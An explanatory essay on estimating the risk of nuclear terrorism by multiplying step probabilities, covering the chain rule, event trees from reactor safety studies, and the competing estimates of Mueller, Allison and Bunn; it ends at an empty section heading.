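# Multiplying Step Probabilities to Estimate the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism

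## What does multiplying step probabilities mean?

Nuclear terrorism, in the narrow sense, is a nuclear explosion that a non-state group sets off deliberately. It has never happened, but governments still have to decide how much to spend on preventing it. Since the early 2000s, several analysts have tried to estimate its probability. Many of them use a step model, which splits an outcome into required steps, gives each step a probability and multiplies the probabilities. The hard part is stating what each number is a probability of and which assumptions it depends on.

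### The pathway and the missing record

In outline, a group decides to carry out a nuclear attack, acquires a weapon or the material for one, makes a usable device, moves it to a target and detonates it. Analysts divide this process into steps differently. Moore's (2006) review essay *Nuclear Terrorism*, which argued that two well-known books had exaggerated the threat, listed four elements: motivation, material, "mind-power" (expertise) and movement. Other writers divide the process into many more steps.

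Acquisition is especially important, however many steps are counted. The material needed is plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is uranium processed so that it can be used in a nuclear weapon. Today's terrorist groups would struggle to produce either one, according to *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. A group would therefore probably have to obtain a state's weapon, or obtain a state's material and use it to build an improvised nuclear device, a crude bomb. A serious effort to obtain a weapon or material is an acquisition attempt. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both made such attempts, and both failed.

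Most risks can be estimated by counting past events, without a step model. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, give the example of an insurer who estimates the chance that a young man will crash his car by counting young men and crashes. They point out that even ordinary terrorism is common enough to count, since one database holds about thirty thousand attacks from 1968 to 2006. For nuclear terrorism the count is zero, which is compatible with an annual probability of one in a hundred or one in a billion and does little to distinguish between them.

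The probability here has to be a degree of belief, a number for how strongly an analyst expects the event. It must obey the laws of probability, but nobody has measured it. Analysts usually anchor such beliefs on similar events whose frequency they know. Nothing is very similar to a terrorist nuclear explosion as a whole, but some of the steps toward one have precedents. There are a few known thefts of nuclear material, a large literature on smuggling and black markets, and the record of what particular groups have managed to build. This is the reason for splitting the problem into steps. The astronomer Frank Drake took the same approach in the early 1960s with his equation for the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, which multiplies a string of factors because no one could guess the total directly.

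Splitting a probability into steps does not supply missing data. The later factors in the Drake equation are still guesses, and so is the first step of the nuclear pathway, a group's decision to try. Downes and Hobbs go further, arguing that the available records are so distantly related to nuclear terrorism that no overall figure means much. They still keep the models as a way to make analysts show where they disagree.

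### The chain rule

Let A, B and C be three things that must all happen. The rule for the probability that they do is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The second and third factors are conditional probabilities, meaning that each is the probability of an event given that certain other events have happened. The chain rule is a theorem that holds for any events, and nobody in the dispute over nuclear terrorism rejects it. But an analyst can misapply it by using P(B) where P(B given A) belongs.

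An example with invented numbers shows the size of the error. Out of 1,000 groups, 100 obtain nuclear material (A), 100 have a competent technical team (B), and 100 have a dependable smuggling route (C), so A, B and C each have a plain probability of 0.1. Multiplying these gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one group in the 1,000.

Suppose instead that the three advantages tend to occur in the same groups. Of the 100 groups with material, 40 also have the team, and 20 of those 40 also have the route. The chain rule gives 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02, which is 20 groups. Each advantage on its own is as rare as before, but the plain product is now too low by a factor of twenty.

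The plain product can also be too high. Suppose that having the material makes a group no more likely to have the team, but that the theft alerts the police, who start watching the known routes, so that a group with both material and team has only a 2 percent chance of a dependable route. Then the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0002, and the plain figure of 0.001 is five times too high. An analyst who does not know how the steps affect one another cannot tell whether the plain product is too high or too low.

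Two steps are independent when success at one does not change the probability of success at the other, so that P(B given A) equals P(B). If all the steps are independent, multiplying their unconditional probabilities gives the correct probability that every step succeeds; otherwise, the product is correct only by coincidence.

Another error can arise when each step requires all the earlier ones. A group cannot detonate a device it does not have, so the plain probability of detonation, taken over all groups that set out, already includes the difficulty of every earlier step. That probability is the answer the model is meant to find, and multiplying it by the probabilities of the earlier steps counts the same obstacles twice. Each step's probability should instead be the chance that a group succeeds given that it has completed every earlier step, and a group that has come that far may be very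 unusual.

### Event trees

A step model follows one path. An event tree shows many paths, branching from a starting event through later events, each with a conditional probability, to the possible outcomes. The probability of a path is the product of the numbers along it, and if several paths lead to the same outcome, their probabilities add. A product for theft by an insider, for example, covers only that route to nuclear terrorism; purchase on a black market or a gift from a government needs its own branch. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a follow-up to the earlier study, says that a reliable analysis has to describe, in principle completely, all the ways of reaching the outcome. A model that leaves out a route gives too low a total, even if its other numbers are accurate.

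Event trees became prominent in risk analysis through work on reactor safety. According to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), officials of the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to convince the public that serious reactor accidents were very unlikely, but for years they lacked the data and methods to prove it. No reactor of the relevant kind had melted down, so they could not estimate the probability from past meltdowns. In 1972 Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed calculating the probabilities of a great many chains of component failures and combining them to estimate the overall risk. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* calls the result a first of its kind. The NRC, which had by then taken over reactor regulation, published it in October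 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study, better known as WASH-1400.

The study's first appendix, NRC's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), builds a tree from one starting event, a break in a coolant pipe. The tree then branches on five safety functions: shutting the reactor down, cooling the core, removing radioactivity from the air inside the containment building, removing heat from the building, and keeping the building intact. Each works or fails, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 paths.

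Many such paths make no physical sense. If cooling fails in the first minutes, the core melts whether or not the later phase of cooling would have worked. One version of the tree leaves out shutdown and divides cooling into an early and a late phase. The engineers removed the impossible combinations from this version, which reduced it from 32 paths to 12. They then added a thirteenth path for the loss of electric power, because that would disable nearly all the safety systems at once.

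Rasmussen's team did not assume that the steps were independent. The appendix warns that the form of the tree "does not imply independence among failure events", and it gives the same failure different probabilities on different branches, using P(B given A) rather than P(B). In one type of reactor, for example, a single control system starts both the removal of radioactivity and the removal of heat. If radioactivity removal has worked, the control system must have worked too, so it cannot be the reason heat removal fails. If radioactivity removal has failed, the control system may have failed, and the probability that heat removal also fails has to allow for this.

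Although the study treated the branches carefully, its executive summary presented very low accident probabilities with more confidence than the data justified. Critics challenged the calculations. The NRC set up an outside review in 1977 and eventually disavowed the summary. The study's reputation recovered only after a major reactor accident.

Analysts of terrorism borrowed the tree but changed the events in it. The first event is a group's decision to attempt an attack, and the last is the detonation. Engineers can estimate a reactor valve's failure rate from the history of many similar valves, and the rate doesn't change while they work. A terrorist group, however, learns, chooses its route with the defences in view, and may give up or try something else when the defences change. This is the basis of the objection, discussed later, to assigning fixed probabilities to a group's choices.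 Groups also differ from one another far more than valves of one model do, so a probability for "a terrorist group" is an average over a very mixed class.

The 1975 appendix adapted its trees from the decision trees of business analysis. It renamed them event trees because reactor safety systems are largely automatic and an accident involves few decisions. An event tree for terrorism has to deal with decisions again, at nearly every branch.

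### From attempts to years

Multiplying the step probabilities gives a per-attempt probability, the chance that one acquisition attempt ends in a nuclear explosion. Policymakers usually want the annual probability, the chance of at least one terrorist nuclear explosion in a year, which also depends on the number of attempts.

Call the per-attempt probability p. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If there are A attempts in a year, each with the same p and each independent of the others, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^A. The chance that at least one succeeds is what remains:

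annual probability = 1 − (1 − p)^A.

If p is 1 percent and there are two attempts a year, the probability of at least one success in a year is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 percent. Over ten years at the same rate, there are twenty attempts and the probability is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. The ten-year probability can also be calculated from the annual probability P as 1 − (1 − P)^10. Multiplying p by the number of attempts gives nearly the same result when both are small (two attempts at 1 percent make roughly 2 percent), but it overestimates the probability over long periods and eventually gives values above one.

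A small annual risk accumulates over a lifetime. Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer writing about the failure of nuclear deterrence between states, points out that if the risk of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, a child born today would have a less than even chance of living about eighty-five years without one. By the formula, the chance of a nuclear war in that time is 57 percent.

Annual risk depends on both p and A, so very different assumptions can produce the same figure. Twenty attempts a year, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, give almost the same annual risk as two attempts with a one-in-a-hundred chance each, about 2 percent. An analyst who thinks a nuclear attack is extremely hard could therefore agree on the annual risk with one who thinks it is merely hard, if the first also believes that many more groups are trying. Comparing a per-attempt probability with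 an annual one requires an estimate of the number of attempts per year.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent of each other. If some years or groups are much more dangerous than others, so that successes would cluster, the chance of at least one success is lower than the formula gives for the same average p. Dependence between the steps of a single attempt is a separate problem. If that dependence is positive, multiplying the step probabilities gives too low a chance of success, so correcting for the two kinds of dependence can move an estimate in opposite directions.

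### The spread

The published estimates span nine orders of magnitude. Downes and Hobbs give the range as one in three billion, from the political scientist John Mueller, to more than one in two, from Graham Allison of Harvard. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist also at Harvard, estimated 29 percent over a decade, which converts to a little over 3 percent a year.

Downes and Hobbs incorrectly label both ends of the range as annual probabilities. Allison judged that an attack was more likely than not in the decade ahead, and even odds over ten years come to about 7 percent a year. Mueller's one in three billion is a product for a single attempt. With a generous assumption of ten attempts a year, his figure becomes one in 300 million a year, which is still about twenty million times smaller than Allison's.

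## How did John Mueller reach odds of one in three billion?

The figure goes back to *The Atomic Terrorist*, a conference paper that Mueller (2008) presented at the University of Chicago. He listed twenty things that would all have to go right before a terrorist group could explode a nuclear bomb, and put the chance of success at worse than one in a million. He then worked the argument into a book, *Atomic Obsession* (Mueller, 2010), which has one chapter on the task facing such a group, one on its likelihood and one on what al-Qaeda had tried.

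Mueller objects that people who warn of nuclear terrorism consider the obstacles one at a time. They argue that a group could get past each one, with difficulty, and leave the impression that it could get past them all. Mueller accepts that each obstacle can be overcome, but argues that getting past a long series of them can still be close to impossible. He multiplies probabilities to show how quickly the odds shrink.

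### Choosing a route

Mueller thinks it highly improbable that a government, even one run by extremists, would give a terrorist group a finished bomb. Investigators could probably trace the bomb to its maker, before or after it exploded. The donor would also lose control of the weapon, and the group might use it on a target the donor had not approved, or on the donor. Mueller adds that no nuclear state has ever given even a close ally a bomb to use independently, and that China refused North Korea's request for one during the Cold War. Al-Qaeda would be an especially poor candidate, since its list of enemies includes every government in the Middle East. Matthew Bunn, who takes the overall threat far more seriously, agrees that a ruler who wants to stay in power is very unlikely to take this risk.

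Mueller thinks terrorists would have little better chance of success if they tried to steal or buy a finished bomb. In the best-known story of missing weapons, the Russian general Alexander Lebed said on American television in 1997 that dozens of "suitcase bombs" had disappeared. He later took it back, and weapons of that kind need constant maintenance to remain usable. Russia and Pakistan have good reason to guard their arsenals, because terrorists threaten both countries. A thief would also face a worldwide pursuit. The stolen bomb would have built-in safeguards, and very few people would know how to set it off.

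That leaves an improvised nuclear device made from stolen or illegally bought HEU. Most of the experts Mueller cites also consider this the most likely route, and his twenty barriers describe only this route.

Mueller calculated one branch of the event tree, the homemade bomb, and judged the others to be smaller. He defends that judgement by noting that most of the alarmed experts agree with it. But those experts think a homemade bomb is far more likely than he does. Someone who puts its probability at one in a hundred can think a gift or a theft less likely than that without thinking it less likely than one in three billion. If a group had even a one-in-ten-million chance of getting a finished bomb, that branch would be about 350 times as large as the one Mueller calculated, and his twenty barriers would hardly affect the total.

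### The twenty barriers

Mueller compiled the list from his own account of the task, which draws on the journalist William Langewiesche, the security analyst Michael Levi and several weapons scientists. The items appear in the order the group would face them, and the group has to get past every one.

| Stage | What has to go right |
|---|---|
| Getting the material | (1) The group finds a poorly secured source with enough HEU. (2) It enters the area unnoticed. (3) It corrupts several competent insiders. (4) They stay loyal and leak nothing. (5) They hand over genuine, usable material, and the deal is neither a fraud nor a police sting. |
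| Getting it away | (6) The group carries the material across the country ahead of its pursuers. (7) Smugglers take it over a border and resist any reward money. |
| Making the device | (8) The group sets up a workshop without raising suspicion. (9) It recruits a skilled team that stays loyal. (10) The team gathers without relatives or colleagues talking. (11) It has an adequate design and can adapt it without a test. (12) Nothing important goes wrong in manufacture. (13) The team lets nothing slip. (14) The police do not find the project. (15) The neighbours notice nothing odd. |
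| Delivering it | (16) The device reaches a border undetected. (17) It travels to the target country. (18) A loyal and skilled team is ready there. (19) The device enters the country and the team receives it. (20) A crew takes it to the target and sets it off, and it works. |

Most of these barriers concern secrecy and trust. Only one or two of the twenty concern manufacture, which weapons scientists describe as very demanding, and Mueller presents this as a choice that favours the terrorists. The choice also makes his result depend mostly on how insiders, smugglers, neighbours and police would behave, and nobody has success rates for those.

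Mueller chose twenty barriers partly for convenience. He says he kept the list to a reasonable length and could have split several entries. The fifth, for example, could be three separate barriers. Each split would shrink the product if he gave every new barrier the same probability as the old ones.

### The multiplication

Mueller does not estimate the barriers separately. He gives all twenty the same probability, starting with a 50 percent chance at each, which he considers far too favourable to the terrorists. He then tries one in three, which he calls somewhat more realistic:

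(1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576

(1/3)^20 = 1/3,486,784,401

The second result is one in three billion, which Mueller also rounds to one in 3.5 billion. Lowering the chance at each of the twenty barriers from a half to a third reduces the product by a factor of about 3,300. He also regards one in ten as a realistic chance at each barrier, which would make the product one in a hundred billion billion.

Mueller doesn't derive the one-in-three odds from any data. He says a few barriers, such as the thirteenth and sixteenth, might deserve better than even odds, while the chance of getting past others, including the first, fourth, fifth, ninth and twelfth, is very small or shrinking. He expects that estimating each barrier separately would give much the same product, or a smaller one.

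That is correct if the twenty probabilities still average one third, because for a fixed average the product is largest when all the numbers are equal. Ten barriers at one half and ten at one sixth also average one third, but their product is about one in 62 billion. It can be wrong if the average is higher. With fifteen easy barriers at 90 percent and five very hard ones at 10 percent, the product is about one in 486,000. To reach one in three billion, most of the barriers must be hard, or a few must have odds far worse than one in ten.

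Both products are for a single attempt, but Mueller also calculates the odds for repeated attempts. With a hundred serious attempts, the chance of at least one success is about one in 10,000 if the chance of clearing each barrier is one in two, and about one in 35 million if it is one in three. With a thousand attempts, the figures are about one in a thousand and one in 3.5 million. He thinks that even hundreds of attempts are unrealistic and that a dozen or so is easier to imagine. He also expects later attempts to be harder, because the authorities could repair the weakness revealed by each failure.

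Mueller admits in a note that a serious attempt is hard to define. It has to involve more than an internet search, but he cannot say exactly how much more. A looser definition would count more attempts and give each a lower chance of success.

### Estimate or illustration?

Mueller introduces the exercise as tentative and exploratory, "or perhaps simply as illustrative", and invites readers who distrust such numbers to skip it. He thinks the description of the task is enough to show how hard it is. But a few pages later he calls one in 3.5 billion an "estimate", and he ends the chapter by suggesting that people might accept a risk of one in a million or one in three billion per attempt.

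His final position is more cautious than either number. He writes that the odds are not necessarily one in 3.5 billion, but that they are nothing like one in ten, one in a hundred or one in a thousand. This claim is much easier to defend, because a group would need about a 71 percent chance at each of the twenty barriers to have a one in a thousand chance of clearing them all. A reader could reject one in three as much too low, substitute 60 percent, and still agree with Mueller that success is very unlikely. At 80 percent, though, the overall chance is a little over 1 percent, and his conclusion fails. He concedes in another note that "everything depends on the plausibility of the probability estimates".

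Mueller says he tried to make the barriers "independent, or effectively independent", while recognising that most of them come in sequence. A group has to find a weakly guarded store before it can steal from it, but in his view finding the store has little effect on whether the theft succeeds. Equipping a workshop and recruiting people to work in it are likewise separate jobs.

In practice, Mueller assumes that the steps are independent. He never asks how a group's earlier successes should change its later chances, and his calculation cannot reflect such a change because it uses one in three for all twenty steps. His wording does often fit a more favourable reading, in which each one in three is a conditional probability and the product does not require independence.

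Mueller allows that there may be "at least a few synergies". His example is a group that favors loyalty over skill when recruiting, which lowers its chance of being discovered but also its chance of building a working bomb. He does not discuss the possibility that a group good enough to pass the early barriers would be unusually good at passing the later ones. To cover all such problems, he offers to raise the odds a thousandfold, to one in 3.5 million, but gives no reason for choosing a thousand. He says this increase would scarcely change his conclusion.

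### The evidence behind the low numbers

The firmest evidence concerns the material. Mueller reports that known thefts of HEU totaled less than 16 pounds, far too little for a bomb. Thefts of weapons-grade material peaked in 1994 and then declined. None of the thieves had a link to al-Qaeda or a buyer waiting, and the authorities caught nearly all of them while they were trying to sell. Robin Frost, an analyst Mueller relies on, found no true demand except from government agents running stings. Levi also doubted that a real nuclear black market existed.

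This is good evidence about the thieves who failed. A thief who already had a buyer would not have needed to look for one, and would have been harder to catch. Mueller grants that some thefts may have gone undiscovered. He argues that stolen HEU is so difficult to sell that any serious theft would have to be on consignment, with the buyer lined up in advance. That is plausible, but a record of failed sellers is least informative about that kind of theft.

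Mueller cites scientists on the barriers to manufacturing a bomb. Christoph Wirz and Emmanuel Egger, physicists at Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, concluded that a non-state group could hardly make one. Stephen Younger, a former head of nuclear weapons research at Los Alamos, thought it far-fetched that terrorists working in isolation could do so. Mueller also uses an older report by five Los Alamos scientists, who described many difficulties and dangers but thought that a group with adequate preparation could deal with them.

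Mueller then argues that al-Qaeda barely tried. Using evidence from a captured computer, the Norwegian researcher Anne Stenersen found that the group had set aside some $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction, apparently for crude chemical and perhaps some biological work. By comparison, Aum Shinrikyo seems to have spent $30 million on its sarin programme alone. The often repeated story that Osama bin Laden tried to buy uranium in Sudan around 1993 comes from one informant, who had embezzled money from al-Qaeda and lied in his early interviews. Two others who knew about the group's dealings there, including the man who supposedly made the purchase, said it never happened.

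The physicist David Albright concluded from the evidence in Afghanistan that al-Qaeda had been building a serious programme and would probably have obtained nuclear weapons eventually if it had kept its base there. Mueller finds this hard to reconcile with the crude documents that Albright describes, and with the thousands of specialists such a programme would need. Albright himself considered the chance of an al-Qaeda nuclear explosion low after the 2001 invasion.

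Only some of the al-Qaeda evidence is relevant to the product of the twenty probabilities. A shortage of money would lower a group's chances at any barrier where it has to pay people or buy equipment. A lack of interest is a reason to expect few attempts, but it cannot justify a low probability at any barrier, because Mueller's calculation starts with a group that is making a concerted effort to get a bomb.

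### Allison's objections to the list

Graham Allison had clashed with Mueller before the 2008 paper. Allison (2007), in *The three "nos" knows*, a response to a magazine article, called Mueller's main claims about nuclear terrorism "profoundly mistaken". Allison (2009), in *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, addressed the list of barriers and wrote that Mueller's approach "misunderstands probabilistic risk assessment".

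Allison argued that some of the steps should have a probability of 100 percent, because any group that tries to acquire material must already have completed them. He did not say which steps. Removing three would raise the per-attempt figure from one in 3.5 billion to one in 129 million. But if an attempt begins only after those steps, fewer groups make one, and the annual probability need not change. Allison therefore identified an ambiguity in where an attempt starts rather than an error in the total.

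He also called some barriers unnecessary, such as the skilled team waiting in the target country. Dropping that one barrier triples the odds, to about one in 1.2 billion. In his book, Mueller similarly concedes that exploding the device on a ship in port would partly collapse the last four barriers. Even if it removed them completely, the product would be one in 43 million.

A more damaging objection is that the theft might go unnoticed. Mueller assumes that the authorities would soon notice it, whereas Allison says that in 18 documented cases of trafficking in HEU or plutonium, nobody had reported the seized material missing. (Bunn, whom Allison quotes on this, says "nearly all".) If nobody notices the theft, at least four of Mueller's barriers are much lower: there are no pursuers on the road, no reward money to tempt the smugglers, no police on high alert around the workshop, and no special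 watch on cargo. All four depend on whether the theft is noticed, so treating them as separate obstacles overstates the difficulty.

Mueller answers in the book that better safeguards and accounting make an undetected theft less and less likely. But he also recommends establishing a reliable inventory of the world's nuclear material, which suggests he did not think one existed.

### Theft, manufacture and smuggling

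Allison also disputes the evidence on theft. In 2005 the CIA director, Porter Goss, told the Senate that enough Russian material was unaccounted for to make a weapon. That material was not necessarily stolen, but Goss could not rule out theft. Allison also cites Oleg Khinsagov, a Russian arrested in Georgia in 2006 with 100 grams of HEU, who claimed to have kilograms more. Mueller mentions what appears to be the same arrest as an example of how a failed sale helps investigators trace leaks, but neither he nor Allison establishes whether the extra kilograms existed.

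Allison agrees that producing nuclear material is the hardest part, but he distinguishes it from making a bomb once a group has the material. He quotes the weapons designer Theodore Taylor, who considered making the bomb very easy, and reports that American weapons laboratories built a device from commercially available components at the request of Joe Biden, then a senator. Their success is weak evidence about terrorists, because the laboratories employ some of the most experienced weapons designers in the world. Mueller recalls that Taylor warned in the 1970s that it might soon be too late to prevent a few homemade bombs, and that none had appeared about thirty-five years later.

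Smuggling is the only part of the dispute where both men give success rates. Allison cites figures that the authorities seized about 13 percent of the cocaine that reached Mexico on its way to the United States, and he sees no reason why a bomb should be much harder to bring in. Mueller cites an estimate that 35 to 70 percent of cocaine sent from South America never arrives. He argues that traffickers can tolerate such losses because they send many loads, but that a group with a single bomb might not accept the risk.

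That is a good argument about whether a group would try, but it supports his number less. Barriers 16, 17 and 19 cover the journey from the workshop into the target country. At one in three each, the device has a one in 27 chance of getting past all three, or just under 4 percent. By Mueller's own figures, 30 to 65 percent of the cocaine gets through, roughly eight to eighteen times as much. He does not show that a nuclear device is that much harder to smuggle than cocaine, though it may well be harder, especially if the police are looking for it.

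### Zimmerman and the price of a bomb

In 2006, before Mueller drew up the twenty barriers, the nuclear physicist Peter Zimmerman and the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis published *The Bomb in the Backyard* in *Foreign Policy*. They estimated that terrorists could carry out the whole operation for about $10 million, and warned against taking comfort from the fact that no attack had happened.

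Mueller replies that $10 million would buy the loyalty of perhaps three people. Anyone who learned the purpose of the plot could demand more money or go to the police, and he thinks bribes alone could cost ten times what Zimmerman and Lewis allowed for everything. Both figures are guesses, but the risk of extortion is a reason to expect costs to rise as the conspiracy grows. Mueller answers the warning about false comfort by saying that an event is not likely just because it is possible.

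The two men disagree less about some of the facts. In another 2006 article, Zimmerman and a co-author wrote that there were probably no missing nuclear weapons for sale. Mueller cites the same article to support his claims that thieves had no buyers and that a group would have to rely on criminals and corrupt officials. Zimmerman accepted much of the evidence for individual barriers but still considered the danger serious.

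### Likelihood and consequences

Mueller's book appeared at about the same time as Allison's 2009 article, so in it he answers arguments that were already in circulation. In a summary of *Atomic Obsession*, Mueller (2012) lists several later versions of his case, but none of the titles is a direct reply to that article.

Allison also argued that because risk is likelihood times consequences, and the consequences here are so terrible, it matters little whether the likelihood is 1 percent or 20 percent. Mueller agrees that consequences count, but thinks some probabilities are low enough to ignore, as people ignore the chance that Britain will fire its missiles at the United States. Allison's range starts at 1 percent, far above anything Mueller would accept. Allison says a bomb in Times Square at noon would kill half a million people. That is 5,000 expected deaths at a probability of 1 percent,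 but only about one seven-thousandth of a death per attempt at one in 3.5 billion.

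## How did Matthew Bunn reach a risk of about 3 percent a year?

In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, published two years before Mueller presented his twenty barriers, Bunn (2006) calculated a 29 percent chance of an attack somewhere in the world within ten years. His model also multiplies probabilities, but it starts from the number of groups that want a bomb and how often they try to get one. It then follows each attempt through only three stages: acquisition, construction and delivery.

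One earlier model that Bunn cites gave every facility with bomb material a fixed chance of theft, so doubling the number of facilities doubled the risk. Another made the risk proportional to the quantity of material. Bunn thought it more realistic to assume that a few groups make a few attempts to get material. Then a site with enough material for a thousand bombs is little more dangerous than a site with enough for ten. Adding sites still raises the risk, because a new site may have security weak enough for a group to rob it.

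### The parameters

Bunn's model includes only groups that have decided to attempt nuclear violence and are capable enough to have some chance of success. He assumes that there are two such groups and that each has a 0.3 probability of making a serious acquisition attempt in a given year. In the model, a group can make at most one attempt a year.

Bunn divides the attempts among four routes because governments would need different policies to block each one. In outsider theft, people with no access to the site raid it or break in. Insider theft relies on someone with authorised access, and includes plots in which insiders help outsiders. The third route is buying stolen weapons or material on a black market, and the fourth is persuading a government to hand them over. Multiplying each route's share of the attempts by its success rate gives its contribution to the overall chance of acquisition.

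| Route | Share of attempts | Chance of success | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider theft | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Insider theft | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Transfer by a government | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All four | 1.0 | | 0.20 |

A group has a 0.4 chance of turning what it has acquired into a working bomb, which includes moving it to wherever the work takes place. Finally, a group with a working bomb has a 0.7 chance of delivering it to the target and detonating it. The 0.7 also accounts for the possibility that the group decides not to use the bomb.

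Both are conditional probabilities, so multiplying them follows the chain rule. In Bunn's equations, each group and each attempt can have its own probabilities, but for simplicity he uses the same ones for all of them in his example.

### The calculation

The chance that one acquisition attempt ends in a nuclear explosion is the total from the table multiplied by the two later stages:

per-attempt probability = 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.20 × 0.28 = 0.056.

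That is about one in eighteen. Two groups with a 0.3 chance each make an average of 0.6 attempts a year, or six in a decade. The annual probability comes from the formula for repeated attempts:

annual probability = 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 = 1 − 0.944^0.6 = 0.034.

Over ten years this becomes

1 − (1 − 0.034)^10 = 0.29.

The exponent of 0.6 looks odd because a year can't contain 0.6 of an attempt. A stricter method is to give each group a 0.3 × 0.056 = 0.0168 chance of an explosion in a year and then combine the two groups. This lowers the annual probability from 3.4 to 3.3 percent, and the ten-year figure still rounds to 29 percent.

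Two misprints in the article could mislead a reader who checks the arithmetic. The line for the per-attempt probability has 0.5 instead of 0.05 for the government route, and the line for the annual probability raises 0.056 instead of 0.944 to the power of 0.6. The first misprint would give 8 percent per attempt, and the second would give 82 percent a year. Bunn's stated results match the correct values, so neither misprint affects his estimate.

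### How many groups, and how often?

Bunn thinks there is a reasonably strong case that no group belonged in the model from the start of the nuclear age until the late 1980s, when Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda began to take shape. For 2006 he puts the number at one or two, with al-Qaeda the main candidate and some Chechen militants a possible second. Counting the more capable jihadi groups separately from al-Qaeda's central organisation would raise the number, but he expects this to add little risk because the smaller groups would have very little chance of success.

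Bunn assumed two terrorist groups, the top of his range. With one group and everything else unchanged, there would be three attempts in a decade and the ten-year risk would be 16 percent.

Bunn's figure for how often groups try is also higher than the rate of known attempts. He counts three to six known acquisition attempts over the previous fifteen years. If two groups were active for most of that time, there were about thirty group-years, so each group made 0.1 to 0.2 known attempts a year. He uses 0.3 because some attempts may have gone undetected, and says the true rate could be 0.3 to 0.4 if a substantial number did.

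At 0.3, two groups would have made nine attempts in fifteen years, so between a third and two-thirds of all attempts must have escaped notice. That is possible. Bunn (2008) told a Senate committee in *The Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* that no intelligence agency was watching Aum Shinrikyo until it released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. He added that some analysts thought al-Qaeda might be hiding its nuclear work by keeping its teams separate, which would explain the lack of evidence. But evidence would also be lacking if al-Qaeda had no such programme.

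Counting only the known attempts gives an annual probability of 1.1 to 2.3 percent and a ten-year probability of 11 to 21 percent. If there were one group making 0.1 attempts a year, it would make one attempt in the decade, and the ten-year risk would be 5.6 percent. The estimate can therefore vary by a factor of five even if the assumed chance that an attempt succeeds stays the same.

Bunn also doubts that the rate of attempts is fixed. He expects many groups to try when they see a good chance of success, so better security could reduce both the number of attempts and their success rate. He includes this effect in one of his policy examples, but the number he uses for it is an assumption.

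### The four routes to acquisition

Bunn found no confirmed case of terrorists attacking a nuclear site or shipment with the clear aim of stealing a weapon or material, so he concludes that outsider theft makes up a small share of attempts. He finds this puzzling, because security at some research reactors with HEU was so poor that terrorists had already shown they could defeat it. He suggests that groups may not have known which sites held the material, may have feared the huge search that would follow an open raid, or may not have been ready to build a bomb.

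Some earlier incidents were ambiguous. Terrorists attacked an American nuclear weapons base in Germany in 1977. According to one published account, they wanted to steal weapons, but the base commander told Bunn that they would have brought a larger force for that. In 2001 terrorist teams scouted Russian warhead stores. After the article appeared, two armed teams broke into South Africa's Pelindaba facility, which held hundreds of kilograms of weapon-grade HEU. Bunn testified that one team spent 45 minutes inside the perimeter and escaped. Nobody established that the intruders wanted the HEU, so the incident is better evidence that a raid could succeed than that terrorists would choose one.

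Insiders had stolen nuclear material, but Bunn knew of no confirmed theft that terrorists had instigated. In the closest case, revealed in a Russian trial in 2003, a businessman had offered $750,000 for plutonium on behalf of a foreign client. Bunn says the client may have had a terrorist link. The headlines of the news reports he cites describe the sellers as con artists who passed off mercury as plutonium, so the case shows that someone wanted to buy plutonium, but not that an insider was willing to supply it.

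Bunn says the shares for both kinds of theft are presumably small, yet his example gives them half of all attempts. If every attempt went through the black market instead, the chance of acquisition would still be 0.20, because that route's success rate equals the average over all four routes. The shares matter much more if groups favour the route with the highest or lowest success rate. The ten-year risk would be 41 percent if every attempt were an insider theft and 8 percent if every attempt were a request to a government.

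Bunn thinks the black market is the only route that groups choose fairly often, because both Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda tried it. Downes and Hobbs object that two groups are a very small sample, especially as neither succeeded. They also read his 0.3 for this route as an annual likelihood, but in the model it is the share of attempts that use the black market. A given group has a 0.3 chance of making any attempt in a given year, so the chance that it tries to buy material that year is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent.

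For a purchase to succeed, someone must first steal the material, and then the seller and buyer must find each other and complete the deal. The evidence on theft is stronger, although Bunn later noted that three of the eighteen confirmed cases on the International Atomic Energy Agency's list appeared to involve accidental losses. He also considers nuclear workers in the former Soviet Union who might have hidden stolen material years earlier. By the time he wrote, they earned a living wage and had less reason to sell, but tighter security could make material already stolen more valuable. He judges this part of the problem small but probably not insignificant.

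Bunn doubts his own estimate that a deal has a 20 percent chance of success. Like Mueller, he notes that the known thieves had no genuine buyers. He allows that more competent thieves may have escaped notice, but if the known cases are reasonably typical, he thinks the chance of a sale is relatively low. He admits that 20 percent may seem too high, given how many sellers have offered worthless goods, but replies that buyers can now test what they are offered. Testing protects buyers from fraud, though it does not help them find a real seller or recognise a police sting. If the success rate were 5 percent instead of 20, the ten-year risk would fall to 23 percent.

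Bunn gives transfers by governments a success rate of only 5 percent, although President George W. Bush had called rogue states clearly the most likely source of such weapons for terrorists. Bunn cites the American intelligence agencies' judgement before the Iraq war that Baghdad was unlikely to sponsor an unconventional attack on the United States unless the regime faced imminent destruction or wanted revenge.

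He adds that the 20 percent share for this route may be too high, since there is no historical evidence of an attempt. If groups redirected those attempts from governments to the other three routes in proportion, the chance of acquisition would rise from 0.20 to about 0.24, and the ten-year risk would rise to 34 percent. The risk would fall slightly, to 28 percent, if they abandoned those attempts.

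### Building and delivering the bomb

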